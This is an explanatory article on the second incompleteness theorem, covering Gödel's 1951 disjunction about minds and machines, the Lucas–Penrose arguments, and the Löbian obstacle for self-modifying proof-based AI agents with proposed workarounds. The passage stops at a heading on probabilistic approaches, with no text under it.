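# Gödel's disjunction and the Löbian obstacle: two uses of the second incompleteness theorem

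## The second incompleteness theorem and Gödel's 1951 argument about minds and machines

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in January 1931, states that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In 1951 Gödel applied the theorem outside mathematics, arguing that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. In 2013 the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff met the same limit in a model of an AI system that rewrites itself. In their model, an agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does. Both arguments depend on the difference between using a set of axioms and being able to prove that those axioms are safe to use.

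### Formal systems and the limits of self-proof

A formal system consists of a precisely specified language, a set of axioms in that language and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A computer must be able to check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by the rules, and the last sentence is a theorem. "F proves φ" means that the formal system F has a proof whose last sentence is φ.

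This checkability connects formal systems to Turing machines, the idealised computers with unlimited memory that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. A Turing machine can list exactly the theorems of a formal system by running through all finite lists of sentences, picking out the proofs and printing their last lines. Conversely, as Feferman explains in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, the sentences that a Turing machine prints, together with their logical consequences, are the theorems of some formal system. We can therefore study what machines can produce by studying what formal systems can prove.

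The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication. Its axioms include simple facts, such as that no natural number plus one equals zero, and the principle of induction, by which a property holds of every number if it holds of zero and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n.

Gödel found a way to use PA, a theory of numbers, as a theory of proofs as well. He assigned a code number to every symbol, sentence and proof. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation on its code number, which can be described in the language of arithmetic. So for each sentence φ there is an arithmetical sentence, written □φ, that is true exactly when some number codes a proof of φ in the system under discussion. Let ⊥ stand for a falsehood such as 0 = 1. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including ⊥, so a system is consistent exactly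 when ¬□⊥ ("there is no proof of ⊥") is true. For a system F, logicians write this sentence as Con(F).

The second incompleteness theorem states that if F is consistent and contains PA (somewhat less arithmetic would do), then F does not prove Con(F). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* outlines the proof. It starts from a sentence G, built so that F proves G ↔ ¬□G, which means that G is true if and only if F does not prove it. If F proved G, that proof would have a code number, a calculation inside F would confirm it, and F would prove □G. By the equivalence F would also prove ¬□G, and so would be inconsistent. Hence a consistent F does not prove G. This whole argument can be carried out inside F, so F proves Con(F) → G. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. John von Neumann, who had heard Gödel announce the first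 incompleteness theorem, independently worked out the second as a corollary and wrote to Gödel about it in November 1930, but Gödel had already sent off his article.

Someone who relies on a system wants more than consistency. They want its theorems to be true. The natural way to express this inside the system is the soundness schema, which consists of all sentences of the form □φ → φ: "if F proves φ, then φ". A system with the whole schema among its theorems would contain a general guarantee of its own proofs. Now take ⊥ for φ. The result is □⊥ → ⊥, and since F refutes ⊥, this is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(F). So the guarantee includes the consistency sentence as one of its cases, and no consistent system of this strength proves its own soundness schema. (Löb's theorem, from 1955, gives the exact extent of the failure: F proves an instance only if it already proves φ.)

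The theorem concerns proof in PA, so it doesn't rule out knowing that PA is consistent. Anyone who accepts the axioms of PA as true of the natural numbers can reason that PA is consistent, because true axioms never lead to 0 = 1. Second-order arithmetic, a stronger system that also covers sets of numbers, proves Con(PA) but not its own consistency sentence. A still stronger system proves that sentence but not its own, and the pattern continues without end.

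### The Gibbs Lecture

Gödel presented his argument about minds and machines on 26 December 1951, in the American Mathematical Society's Gibbs Lecture at Brown University. He never published the text, which first appeared in 1995 in his *Collected Works*. The lecture covers only the mathematics that an idealised mind, with unlimited time and memory, can produce.

Koellner (2018) reconstructs the argument in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* using three sets of sentences. F is the set of sentences that a given formal system proves. K is the set of absolutely provable sentences, those the idealised mind can prove by any means, not just within one fixed system. T is the set of true sentences. The system is correct if everything it proves is true (F ⊆ T). Gödel assumes throughout that the idealised mind proves only truths (K ⊆ T).

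Gödel begins with F and T alone. A correct F always leaves out some truth. For instance, if PA is correct, then it is consistent, so Con(PA) is true, but by the second incompleteness theorem PA does not prove it. This claim does not involve the mind and assumes only that the system is correct.

Gödel's next claim, which involves K, is that whoever knows F to be correct can prove more than F does. Someone who knows with mathematical certainty that the axioms and rules of PA are correct can accept every theorem of PA. They can also infer that PA is consistent, and so prove Con(PA), which PA does not prove. So nobody can consistently claim of any system both that they perceive it to be correct and that it contains all of their mathematics. The premise is stronger than before, since F has to be correct and the mind has to know that it is.

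Gödel had shown only that K goes beyond every formal system that the mind knows to be correct, so he did not conclude that it goes beyond every formal system. Suppose that some system F* proves exactly what the idealised mind can prove, so that K = F*. Since K contains only truths, F* is correct. Then Con(F*) is true and F* does not prove it, so the mind cannot prove it either. Nor can the mind prove its negation, which is false. Con(F*) is therefore absolutely undecidable, meaning that no proof a human mind could conceive would settle it.

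This gives Gödel's disjunction. Either K does not equal any F, and the mind surpasses every machine at mathematics, or some truth lies outside K, or both. Gödel stated the second alternative using Diophantine problems, which are problems about whether polynomial equations have solutions in whole numbers, because every consistency sentence is equivalent to a problem of that kind.

The strange case Gödel left open is K = F*, in which the mind would be equivalent to a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning", as he put it. A being whose arithmetic is exactly PA can prove each axiom and theorem of PA. It may even have a printed copy of the axioms and a note that they describe its own reasoning, but it can never prove that they are free of contradiction. We can see that they are because we know more than PA proves. If F* described our mathematics as PA describes that being's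 arithmetic, we would be in the same position, and our failure to find the limits of our mathematics would make it look limitless to us. Gödel even allowed, in a footnote, that brain science might one day establish with "empirical certainty" that the brain is a Turing machine and how its mathematical part works. The incompleteness theorems exclude only mathematical certainty that the machine is correct. Logicians have since proved that K = F* is consistent even with very generous assumptions about K.

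Gödel believed the first disjunct and rejected the second. As Sieg (2006) recounts in *On mind & Turing's machines*, he agreed with the mathematician David Hilbert that no problem of number theory is undecidable for the human mind. He argued, on philosophical and somewhat Kantian grounds, that human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. If he was right, the disjunction implies that no machine can match the human mind. But he did not think he had proved this, and he hoped a proof would come once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about self-applicable concepts such as truth. To reach his further view, that the mind's work is not reducible to the brain's, he also had to assume that the brain is a finite machine and that every finite machine is equivalent to a Turing machine. Sieg points out that both assumptions are controversial, and the second incompleteness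 theorem supports neither.

### Is the mind consistent, and is K a definite set?

The disjunction assumes that the idealised mind proves only truths. Feferman observes that Gödel needed to assume only that the mind is consistent and accepts PA or something comparable. Under this weaker assumption, a consistent but incorrect F* might prove the false sentence ¬Con(F*), and the mind would then have settled the question of F*'s consistency wrongly. A construction that J. Barkley Rosser published in 1936 avoids this problem by giving, for any consistent system of this strength, a true sentence that the system neither proves nor refutes.

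Even consistency is a strong assumption. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and “Absolute” Truth*, calls it a strong infallibility assumption, because a single contradiction in a formal system is enough to prove every sentence. On this model, a mathematician who asserted that 91 is prime and later that it is not would be committed to every sentence. Mathematicians do make mistakes that last. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map was widely accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Several great logicians, including Gottlob Frege and Alonzo Church, proposed systems of logic that turned out to be inconsistent.

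The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose replies that mathematicians look for the source of an error and correct it, so it is reasonable to treat the idealised mathematician as consistent. This is a fair defence of the disjunction, because the argument requires the idealised mind to be consistent but not to know that it is. An argument that does require this knowledge is harder to defend, and Feferman doubts that even a mind that corrected its errors perfectly could be mathematically certain of its own consistency.

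Charlesworth drops the assumption. He models an agent, which may be a person, a group or a computer, as a function from numbers to numbers. Each input encodes a computer program P and the question whether P ever halts, and the agent has to choose between "P halts" and "P does not halt". His theorem is that either no software reproduces the agent's behaviour, or there is a particular program for which the agent does not choose the true answer. If software reproduced the agent and the agent always chose correctly, that software would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. The agent has to choose between the two answers because, if it could assent to each separately, it could assent to every truth simply by assenting to every sentence, true or false. The theorem holds for minds as fallible as ours, but its second alternative is much weaker than the existence of a problem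 beyond all human proof, since an agent can miss the right answer through carelessness or by giving no answer.

The argument also assumes that the phrase "what an idealised mind can prove" picks out a definite set of sentences, since otherwise K could neither equal F nor differ from it. Using the letter K makes this assumption easy to miss. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, separates it from the mathematics. The mathematical result is that any set S of arithmetical sentences either differs from the set of true ones or is not the set of theorems of any formal system. This follows immediately from Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. Replacing S with K gives Gödel's disjunction, but this step is legitimate only if K is well defined.

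Avron sees no reason to think that it is. Mathematicians disagree about what counts as a proof. Constructivists reject the general use of the law of excluded middle, which classical mathematicians use freely, and some set theorists accept axioms about very large infinite sets that others doubt. These disputes affect arithmetic, because anyone who knows such an axiom to be true also knows an arithmetical consistency sentence that a doubter may be unable to establish. One person's abilities also change over time and depend on their surroundings. Avron suggests that an immortal Archimedes working in isolation might never have discovered Gödel's theorems. Mathematical certainty also comes in degrees, and nobody has said how certain a sentence must be to belong to K.

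Koellner grants the idealisation for the sake of argument and examines what follows, though he is sceptical of it himself. He uses explicit axioms for K: it contains all truths of elementary logic, it is closed under inference, it contains only truths, and whatever the mind can prove, it can prove that it can prove. The logician William Reinhardt derived the disjunction from these axioms and standard ones for arithmetic and truth. The axioms for K are very strong, since K must contain every logical truth and most logical truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. The result is compatible with Avron's objection. Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and it is one provided that some definite K satisfies the axioms, but mathematics cannot show that human minds meet that condition.

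### Lucas and Penrose

Others have claimed more than the disjunction. Lucas (1961) opened *Minds, Machines and Gödel* by saying that Gödel's theorem seemed to him to prove "that Mechanism is false". He argued that if someone offers a machine as a model of the mind, its mathematical output is the set of theorems of some formal system F. The machine cannot produce F's Gödel sentence G as a truth, but we can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. Lucas concluded that the mind is not that machine and, since the same argument works against any machine, that the mind is not a machine at all.

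The problem is the step where we see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes the conditional "if F is consistent, then G", but F proves that conditional too, so the mind has no advantage yet. We can go on to assert G when F is PA, because we know PA to be correct, but we don't know this about an arbitrary F. Lucas has in effect taken Gödel's claim that whoever *knows F to be correct* can prove more than F, and dropped the condition. His argument therefore doesn't rule out a machine F* that equals the mind and that the mind cannot know to be correct.

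Koellner shows how demanding the condition is by adding the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to PA as an axiom. The hypothesis can be expressed as a statement that every number has a certain checkable property. If it is false, some number is a counterexample, a calculation in PA would confirm this, and the enlarged system is inconsistent. If it is true, the system is consistent. In 2018 nobody knew whether it was true. The same kind of system can be built from any other statement of this form, so knowing whether each system is consistent would require the ability to decide all such statements, which no Turing machine has. An argument that credits the mind with that ability at the outset assumes its conclusion.

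Penrose put the claim more carefully in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*: "Human mathematicians are not using a knowably sound algorithm". The word "knowably" makes this Gödel's own claim, which allows for a sound algorithm that we cannot know to be sound. The book also argues that mathematicians cannot even consistently believe that an algorithm governs their reasoning. This further argument needs a theory of truth that applies to sentences about truth, and logicians including Stewart Shapiro and Per Lindström have criticised the argument in detail.

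Lucas had anticipated the objection about consistency. In 1961 he held that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency, since thought would be impossible without that assumption and since we can resolve to give up one side of any contradiction we discover. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect*, adds that he offered a schema for refuting each mechanist in turn, rather than a single knock-down proof. When a mechanist names a machine, the mind answers with that machine's Gödel sentence. On this view, the mechanist has to warrant the machine's consistency, because an inconsistent machine would affirm everything and so could not model a mind. The mind can then proceed "on the word of the mechanist" without working out for itself whether the machine is consistent.

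Resolving to remove contradictions as they turn up does not prove that none remain. Relying on the mechanist's word that F is consistent is the better reply, but Feferman notes that the mechanist can refuse to give it. All the evidence might indicate that the mind works mechanically while nobody has a complete description of the formal system involved, let alone a proof that it is consistent. If the mechanist does vouch for F, the mind has learned something new. Avron imagines Lucas discovering that the arithmetic he could have known at some earlier time coincides with the theorems of a certain system. Lucas can now assert that system's Gödel sentence, but he could not have done so before, so he has not shown that his earlier self was no machine. A computer restricted to PA becomes able to prove PA's Gödel sentence in the same way, when someone adds Con(PA) to its axioms. Lucas counts the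 enlarged computer as a different machine with its own Gödel sentence, but by that standard the Lucas who has taken the mechanist's word is a different mind.

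## Why a proof-based agent cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does

A person decides whether to add Con(PA) to a computer restricted to PA. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, describes a machine that has to make this kind of decision by itself, because it can rewrite its own program or build other machines. In the report's simplest model, Löb's theorem implies that the machine cannot approve a successor like itself.

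### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that contains PA, and let □ stand for provability in T. The theorem, named after the logician Martin Löb, states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof relies on three properties of □:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. Checking a proof is a calculation, and T can carry out the calculation.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Anyone who has a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can join them into a proof of ψ, and T contains enough arithmetic to establish this.
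- T proves □φ → □□φ. In other words, T proves that whatever is provable is provably provable.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to its own provability. For any φ, Gödel's method for constructing G gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ), which means that L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". If T also proves □φ → φ, then it proves every line of the following table.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
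|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | This is one direction of the equivalence for L. |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | T proves line 1, so T proves that line 1 is provable. |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Given line 2, a proof of L yields a proof of □L → φ. |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | A proof of □L → φ and a proof of □L together yield a proof of φ. |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Whatever is provable is provably provable. |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Line 5 supplies the □□L that line 4 requires. |
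| 7 | □φ → φ | This is the assumption. |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 form a chain. |
| 9 | L | Line 8 is equivalent to L. |
| 10 | □L | T proves line 9, so T proves that line 9 is provable. |
| 11 | φ | This follows from lines 8 and 10. |

The first six lines hold for every sentence φ, true or false. The proof first uses the assumption at line 7, and T proves φ at line 11.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is the contradiction ⊥. If T proved Con(T), it would prove the equivalent sentence □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem it would then prove ⊥, which a consistent T cannot do.

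Löb's theorem still allows anyone to use proofs in T. A mathematician who works in PA can check a proof of φ and accept φ. PA even proves "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", because it proves 2 + 2 = 4 and a conditional with a true conclusion is true. But PA does not prove "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", since that would amount to proving that PA is consistent. Someone who reasons in a consistent system can accept any of its theorems after seeing a proof, but cannot prove in that system, in advance, that whatever it proves will be true.

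### The agent and its successor

Yudkowsky announced the report in June 2013 on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, where he explained why the model uses proofs. An AI system that improves itself may rewrite its program many times, and an error in the part that represents its goals could be catastrophic. If each rewrite carried an independent 0.1% risk of such an error, the risk over a thousand rewrites would be about 63%. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves a risk of this kind. With proofs, the risk does not build up from one rewrite to the next, provided the axioms are true. Yudkowsky added that early self-modification would take place inside a computer chip, an environment predictable enough for proofs to apply.

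In the model, an agent A1 can build another agent, A0. Both agents have a goal G, which is a sentence about the world, and both reason in a formal system T. Their world is fully known and has no chance events. Under the criterion of action, an agent performs an act only if it has found a proof in T that the act achieves G.

A1 is considering whether to build A0. Building is an act, so A1 needs a proof that it leads to G. Let b be the sentence "A0 performs this act", for any act available to A0. The natural argument has three steps:

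1. If A0 performs the act, A0 has proved that the act achieves the goal: b → □(b → G).
2. If A0 has proved this, it is true: □(b → G) → (b → G).
3. So if A0 performs the act, the goal is achieved: b → G.

A1 can establish step 1 by inspecting A0's design. It might verify, for example, that A0's motors move only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. Step 3 follows from the other two by elementary logic. (The full model also lets A0 leave the world as it is, so that a successor that finds no proof does no harm.)

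The argument fails at step 2, an instance of the soundness schema for T. By Löb's theorem, A1 can prove □(b → G) → (b → G) only if it can already prove b → G. This limit, known as the Löbian obstacle, means that A1 could approve A0 only by proving for itself that every act A0 might perform would achieve the goal. A0's proofs would then contribute nothing to the decision.

If T's theorems are true, A0 is safe, and a person who knows that they are true can supply step 2. A1 uses all of T's axioms, but the soundness of T is not one of them. If we gave A1 soundness as an extra axiom, it would be reasoning in a stronger system than A0, so the two would no longer reason alike.

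Later in 2013 the mathematician Nik Weaver restated the difficulty in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. He pointed out that an agent building a successor has to affirm every judgement the successor might make that an action is permissible, which is harder than endorsing one such judgement by another agent. A machine deciding whether to rewrite its own code has the same problem, and it cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound.

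### Two registers

Suppose, for example, that A0 controls two memory registers, and the goal is for them to hold two whole numbers with sum 8 and product 12. The answer is 2 and 6. A0 searches for a pair and writes it to the registers only after proving that the pair has the right sum and product.

Suppose A1 wants to show that A0 will not write anything else. Take the pair 3 and 5, whose sum is 8 but whose product is 15. A0 writes this pair only if it finds a proof in T that 3 × 5 = 12. T proves that 3 × 5 = 15, so a proof that the product is 12 would make T inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent T proves everything, including 3 × 5 = 12. So A1 has to prove Con(T) to show that T does not prove this false equation, and by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot.

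A1 can calculate that 2 and 6 solve the puzzle and that 3 and 5 don't, but it can't infer from this which pair A0 will write. It could find out by running A0's search itself and seeing it stop at 2 and 6, but then it would have done all of A0's work.

The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic, because the proof of Löb's theorem uses nothing about □ except the three listed properties and the existence of L. We can read □φ as "the agent believes φ" or "the agent knows φ", and many logics of belief and knowledge give □ the same properties. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics, including S4, S5 and KD45, become inconsistent when they also contain sentences that refer to the agent's own beliefs. In S4 and S5, whatever the agent knows is true, so □φ → φ is a theorem for every φ, and Löb's theorem then makes every φ a theorem. KD45 makes the weaker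 assumption that the agent does not believe a contradiction, but this is □⊥ → ⊥, so Löb's theorem makes ⊥ a theorem. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics, so they are unsuitable for agents that reason about their own reasoning.

### Three requirements that produce the obstacle

The obstacle arises from three requirements together, and giving up any one of them removes it.

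Under what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, an agent should be able to approve a successor without working out its exact acts. The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that an author cannot predict exactly what a character smarter than the author would do. The programmers of a strong chess computer, for instance, know that it will try to win, but if they could predict each of its moves, they could play as well as it does. In the model, A1 follows this principle by proving statements about all the acts open to A0 rather than about the one A0 will choose. If we drop the principle, A1 can calculate what A0 will do and check that act directly, as in the case of the registers. A1 then never needs to trust A0's proofs, but A0 cannot be much more capable than A1.

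The successor must also resemble its builder. An agent design that approves successors of the same design indefinitely is said to tile. Without this requirement, A1 could build a thermostat, whose responses are simple enough to check one by one, or an agent with weaker axioms that A1 can prove sound. Weaver considers a successor that may think but not act, and so is only a theorem-proving assistant. A1 then only has to decide whether to accept particular conclusions, which Weaver regards as manageable. He writes that the problem becomes much harder once the successor may act.

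The remaining requirement is that an agent judge building another agent by the same criterion as any other act. Suppose instead that A1 performed an ordinary act only after proving that the act achieves the goal, but changed its program whenever it could prove that the new program follows these same two rules. A1 can prove that about a copy of itself by inspecting the code, which is all that step 1 requires. It never has to infer that the copy's conclusions are true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

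This solution depends on a sharp boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reject this boundary because an agent is a physical part of its environment. Attaching a new processor changes both the agent and the world outside it, and it's unclear which rule should cover the change. Separate rules can also be unsafe, because an agent whose rules forbid a certain change to its code might build an external device that makes the change for it.

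### Trust in ever weaker theories

Of these options, weakening the successor's axioms departs least from the original model. Let PA+1 be PA plus axioms stating that PA is sound, meaning that for each number n, if PA proves that n has a certain property, then n has it. An agent that uses PA+1 can complete step 2 for a successor that uses PA. PA+2 likewise adds axioms stating that PA+1 is sound, and so on.

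The successor then has to make the same decision with a weaker theory. An agent that starts with PA+3 can build one with PA+2, which can build one with PA+1, which can build one with PA. The agent with PA can approve only successors with still weaker arithmetic. Each generation can prove less than the one before, although self-modification was meant to improve the agent.

Starting higher can lengthen the chain of successors, but the chain remains finite. Let PA+ω combine the axioms of PA+1, PA+2 and all the other finite levels. (Ordinals extend the counting numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after every finite number, and ω + 1 comes after ω.) An agent with PA+ω can approve a successor at any finite level, because the soundness of PA+n is among the axioms of PA+(n+1). But it has to choose some finite level, and if it chooses level one million, at most a million further steps lead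 down to PA. Even if we started at ω + 1 or far beyond, the chain would still end, because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Goodstein sequences show what an agent loses even in the single step from PA+1 to PA. The first term is written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives the second term. That term is written with powers of 3 in the same way, and replacing every 3 with 4 and subtracting 1 gives the third. The base rises by one at each later step. From 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4, it runs 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and keeps growing for an extremely long time. It does reach 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

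Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. His proof replaces the base by ω, which turns each number in the sequence into an ordinal. The number 4 is 2², which becomes ω^ω. The next number, 26, is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, which becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2. The number after that, 41, becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base from 3 to 4 doesn't change the ordinal, since both bases become ω, and subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. So the ordinals decrease at every step even while the numbers grow. A decreasing sequence of ordinals has to end, which is also why every chain of successors ends.

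PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen 2014) describes how close Goodstein came to discovering this. The ordinals in his proof all lie below ε₀, the smallest ordinal for which ω^ε₀ = ε₀. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen had shown that PA is consistent if there are no infinite descending sequences below ε₀, so by the second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove that there are none. Goodstein's first draft claimed that his own theorem was also unprovable in PA. He removed the claim after the logician Paul Bernays objected that his version, in which the base may jump by any amount at each step, cannot be expressed in PA. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that the theorem for ordinary Goodstein sequences is unprovable in PA.

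For any particular starting number, however, PA does prove that the sequence reaches 0. PA can also prove that it has such a proof for each number. But it cannot go from "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0" to "for every n, the sequence from n reaches 0". That step requires assuming that what PA proves is true, and PA+1 adds this assumption. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had not checked their claim that PA+1 proves Goodstein's theorem, but a theorem of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy confirms it. According to *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (Freund 2020), they showed that adding the soundness of PA in this form is equivalent to adding induction up to ε₀, the principle on which Goodstein's proof relies.

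It would be enough for the agent to trust that PA proves no false sentence of the form "some number has this property", where a calculation can check the property. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) shows that PA proves this weaker form of trust equivalent to the claim that all Goodstein sequences whose bases grow by a simple kind of computable rule reach 0. An agent that reasons in PA and does not trust its proofs to this extent therefore also lacks a theorem about ordinary numbers, that all these sequences reach 0.

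Suppose a plan relies on a program that accepts any starting number, runs the Goodstein sequence from it and then switches on a pump. An agent that reasons in PA+1 can prove that the pump eventually comes on for every starting number. Its successor, which reasons in PA, can prove this for each particular number but not for all numbers at once, so it would reject a plan that needs the general guarantee.

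### What the authors did not claim

Yudkowsky wrote in the announcement that the report's content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The model uses first-order logic, the logic of PA, because logicians have well-developed tools for studying how such systems reason about themselves. He acknowledged that this logic is a poor fit for most environments outside a computer chip, and he did not present proof as a route to absolute safety.

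In the discussion below the announcement, he also agreed that nobody needs to solve the Löb problem to build a machine with general intelligence. His narrower concern was how to build a machine that can rewrite itself and still keep the goals its designers intended. Even there, he wrote, it was "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the Löb problem would bring such a machine closer, since the people able to build one might resolve the difficulty as a side effect of something else.

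Yudkowsky justified studying the model by an analogy with chess. He argued that someone who cannot describe a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power does not understand the problem well enough to build one with limited power. Such a description is still far from enough to build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He conceded that he could not be certain the same relation holds between his model and real self-modifying AI.

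The report offers partial workarounds for agents that reason by proof. It leaves open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge its successors, and how an agent with limited computing power should choose among its options. Yudkowsky considered these problems deeper than the Löbian obstacle and regarded the work on proofs as a way of stating them clearly.

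## Proposed ways round the obstacle, and whether it matters

An agent that builds successors with ever weaker axioms reaches PA after finitely many steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe two constructions in which the succession never has to stop.

### A chain of theories with no last member

Herreshoff's construction uses an infinite sequence of theories, T0, T1, T2 and so on. Each Tn consists of PA plus axioms stating that if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever Tn+1 proves is true. (ZF, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, is a standard foundation for mathematics and much stronger than PA.) An agent that reasons in T0 can check by calculation that the condition holds, so it can trust a successor that reasons in T1, which can trust one that reasons in T2. No theory has such axioms about itself, which Löb's theorem would forbid, and none is weaker than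 PA.

The theories are consistent if ZF is. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZF does not prove Con(ZF), so we can add ¬Con(ZF) to ZF without creating a contradiction. Inside this enlarged theory, we can argue from the fact that some number k codes a contradiction in ZF. From Tk onwards the condition fails, so the extra axioms hold trivially and these theories are as sound as PA. Then Tk−1 is sound too, since it adds to PA only the claim that whatever Tk proves is true. The same reasoning shows that each earlier theory is sound, down to T0. The enlarged theory therefore proves every axiom of T0, so a contradiction in T0 would also be a contradiction in the enlarged theory.

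If ZF is consistent, there is no such k, but every Tn proves the false statement ¬Con(ZF). Let Un be Tn plus the axiom Con(ZF). Un proves that Tn+1 is sound, so it proves that Tn+1 does not prove ¬Con(ZF), which means that Un+1 is consistent. Now let R be PA plus the statement that at least one of the U theories is consistent. Reasoning in R, take a consistent Un. It proves that Un+1 is consistent, so it proves all the axioms of R, and R must be consistent. R has proved its own consistency, so R is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that every Un is inconsistent, which means that every Tn proves ¬Con(ZF).

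Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in ZF and switches on a pump if it finds one. An agent that reasons in T0 can prove that the pump will come on. Its errors all concern claims that something will eventually happen. It never proves a false statement that every number has some checkable property, because PA could prove that the counterexample lacks the property, which would make T0 inconsistent.

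Errors of this kind can still ruin a plan. If the goal is for someone to press a button eventually, an agent may leave the task to its successor because the successor acts only on a proof that someone will press it. The successor can leave it to the next agent for the same reason, and if every agent does this, nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

### Safety for κ more steps

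Benja Fallenstein, another researcher who worked with MIRI, found a construction in which all the agents share one theory. Fallenstein called it parametric polymorphism, after a programming technique for writing code that works for many types of data. The theory, PAκ, extends PA with a constant κ that stands for an unspecified natural number. An agent performs an act only after proving that the act is safe for κ more steps. For each formula φ, PAκ has the axiom

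κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ stands for provability in PAκ. If κ is positive and the theory proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of κ − 1.

Suppose A1 wants to build A0, which uses the same theory and criterion as A1. A0 will act only if it has proved that its act is safe for κ steps. By the axiom, the act is then safe for at least κ − 1 steps. Building A0 takes one step, which A1 can check directly, so the plan is safe for κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. A1 can therefore approve A0, and A0 can approve its own successor in the same way.

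The axiom gives φ(κ − 1) rather than φ(κ), so PAκ does not prove its own soundness schema. If φ is the contradiction ⊥, which does not mention κ, the axiom becomes κ > 0 → Con(PAκ). PAκ therefore cannot prove κ > 0, since it would then prove its own consistency.

We can nevertheless prove by induction that PAκ is sound for every value of κ. When κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails. Suppose that all the theorems are true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, the axioms are true if whatever the theory proves about κ is true of n, which we have just supposed. So the theorems are also true for n + 1. The agent cannot complete this argument in PAκ, because doing so would prove that PAκ is consistent.

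The construction suits goals such as "the tank does not overflow in the next κ steps", which is trivially true for zero steps, but not goals such as "the pump comes on within κ steps", because the agent cannot rule out that κ is 0, and the goal is then false. It is also unclear how an agent that reasons with probabilities should estimate κ, which does not measure anything in the world.

### Weaver's assertible sentences

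In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver proposes replacing truth with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular system. His axioms let an agent infer "A is assertible" from A, but not A from "A is assertible". An agent that could make the second inference would be endorsing all proofs at once, including any that had used that inference. Weaver also gives up the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility, because with that law the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" would make a contradiction assertible.

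The resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because the system does not prove the consistency sentence itself. Weaver shows that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that one is assertible.

Weaver then changes the criterion of action, so that if A would permit an act, "A is assertible" permits it too. An agent whose assistant reports a proof of A can now act on the report without checking the proof line by line. To let the assistant act for itself, Weaver also has to repeat the phrase "it is assertible that". The first agent acts after proving the statement "the act achieves the goal" with κ₁ copies of the phrase in front. Its successor uses κ₂ copies, the next agent κ₃, and each number is one less than the one before.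 When the first agent infers that its successor's conclusion is assertible, the inference adds the missing copy.

No infinite sequence of ordinary whole numbers can decrease like this. The system is still consistent, because a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of the equations between the κs, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. He thought it unlikely that the problem, as posed, had any standard solution. His agents prove that the statement "the goal will be achieved" is assertible to an indefinite degree, but they never prove the statement itself.

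### Probabilities instead of proofs

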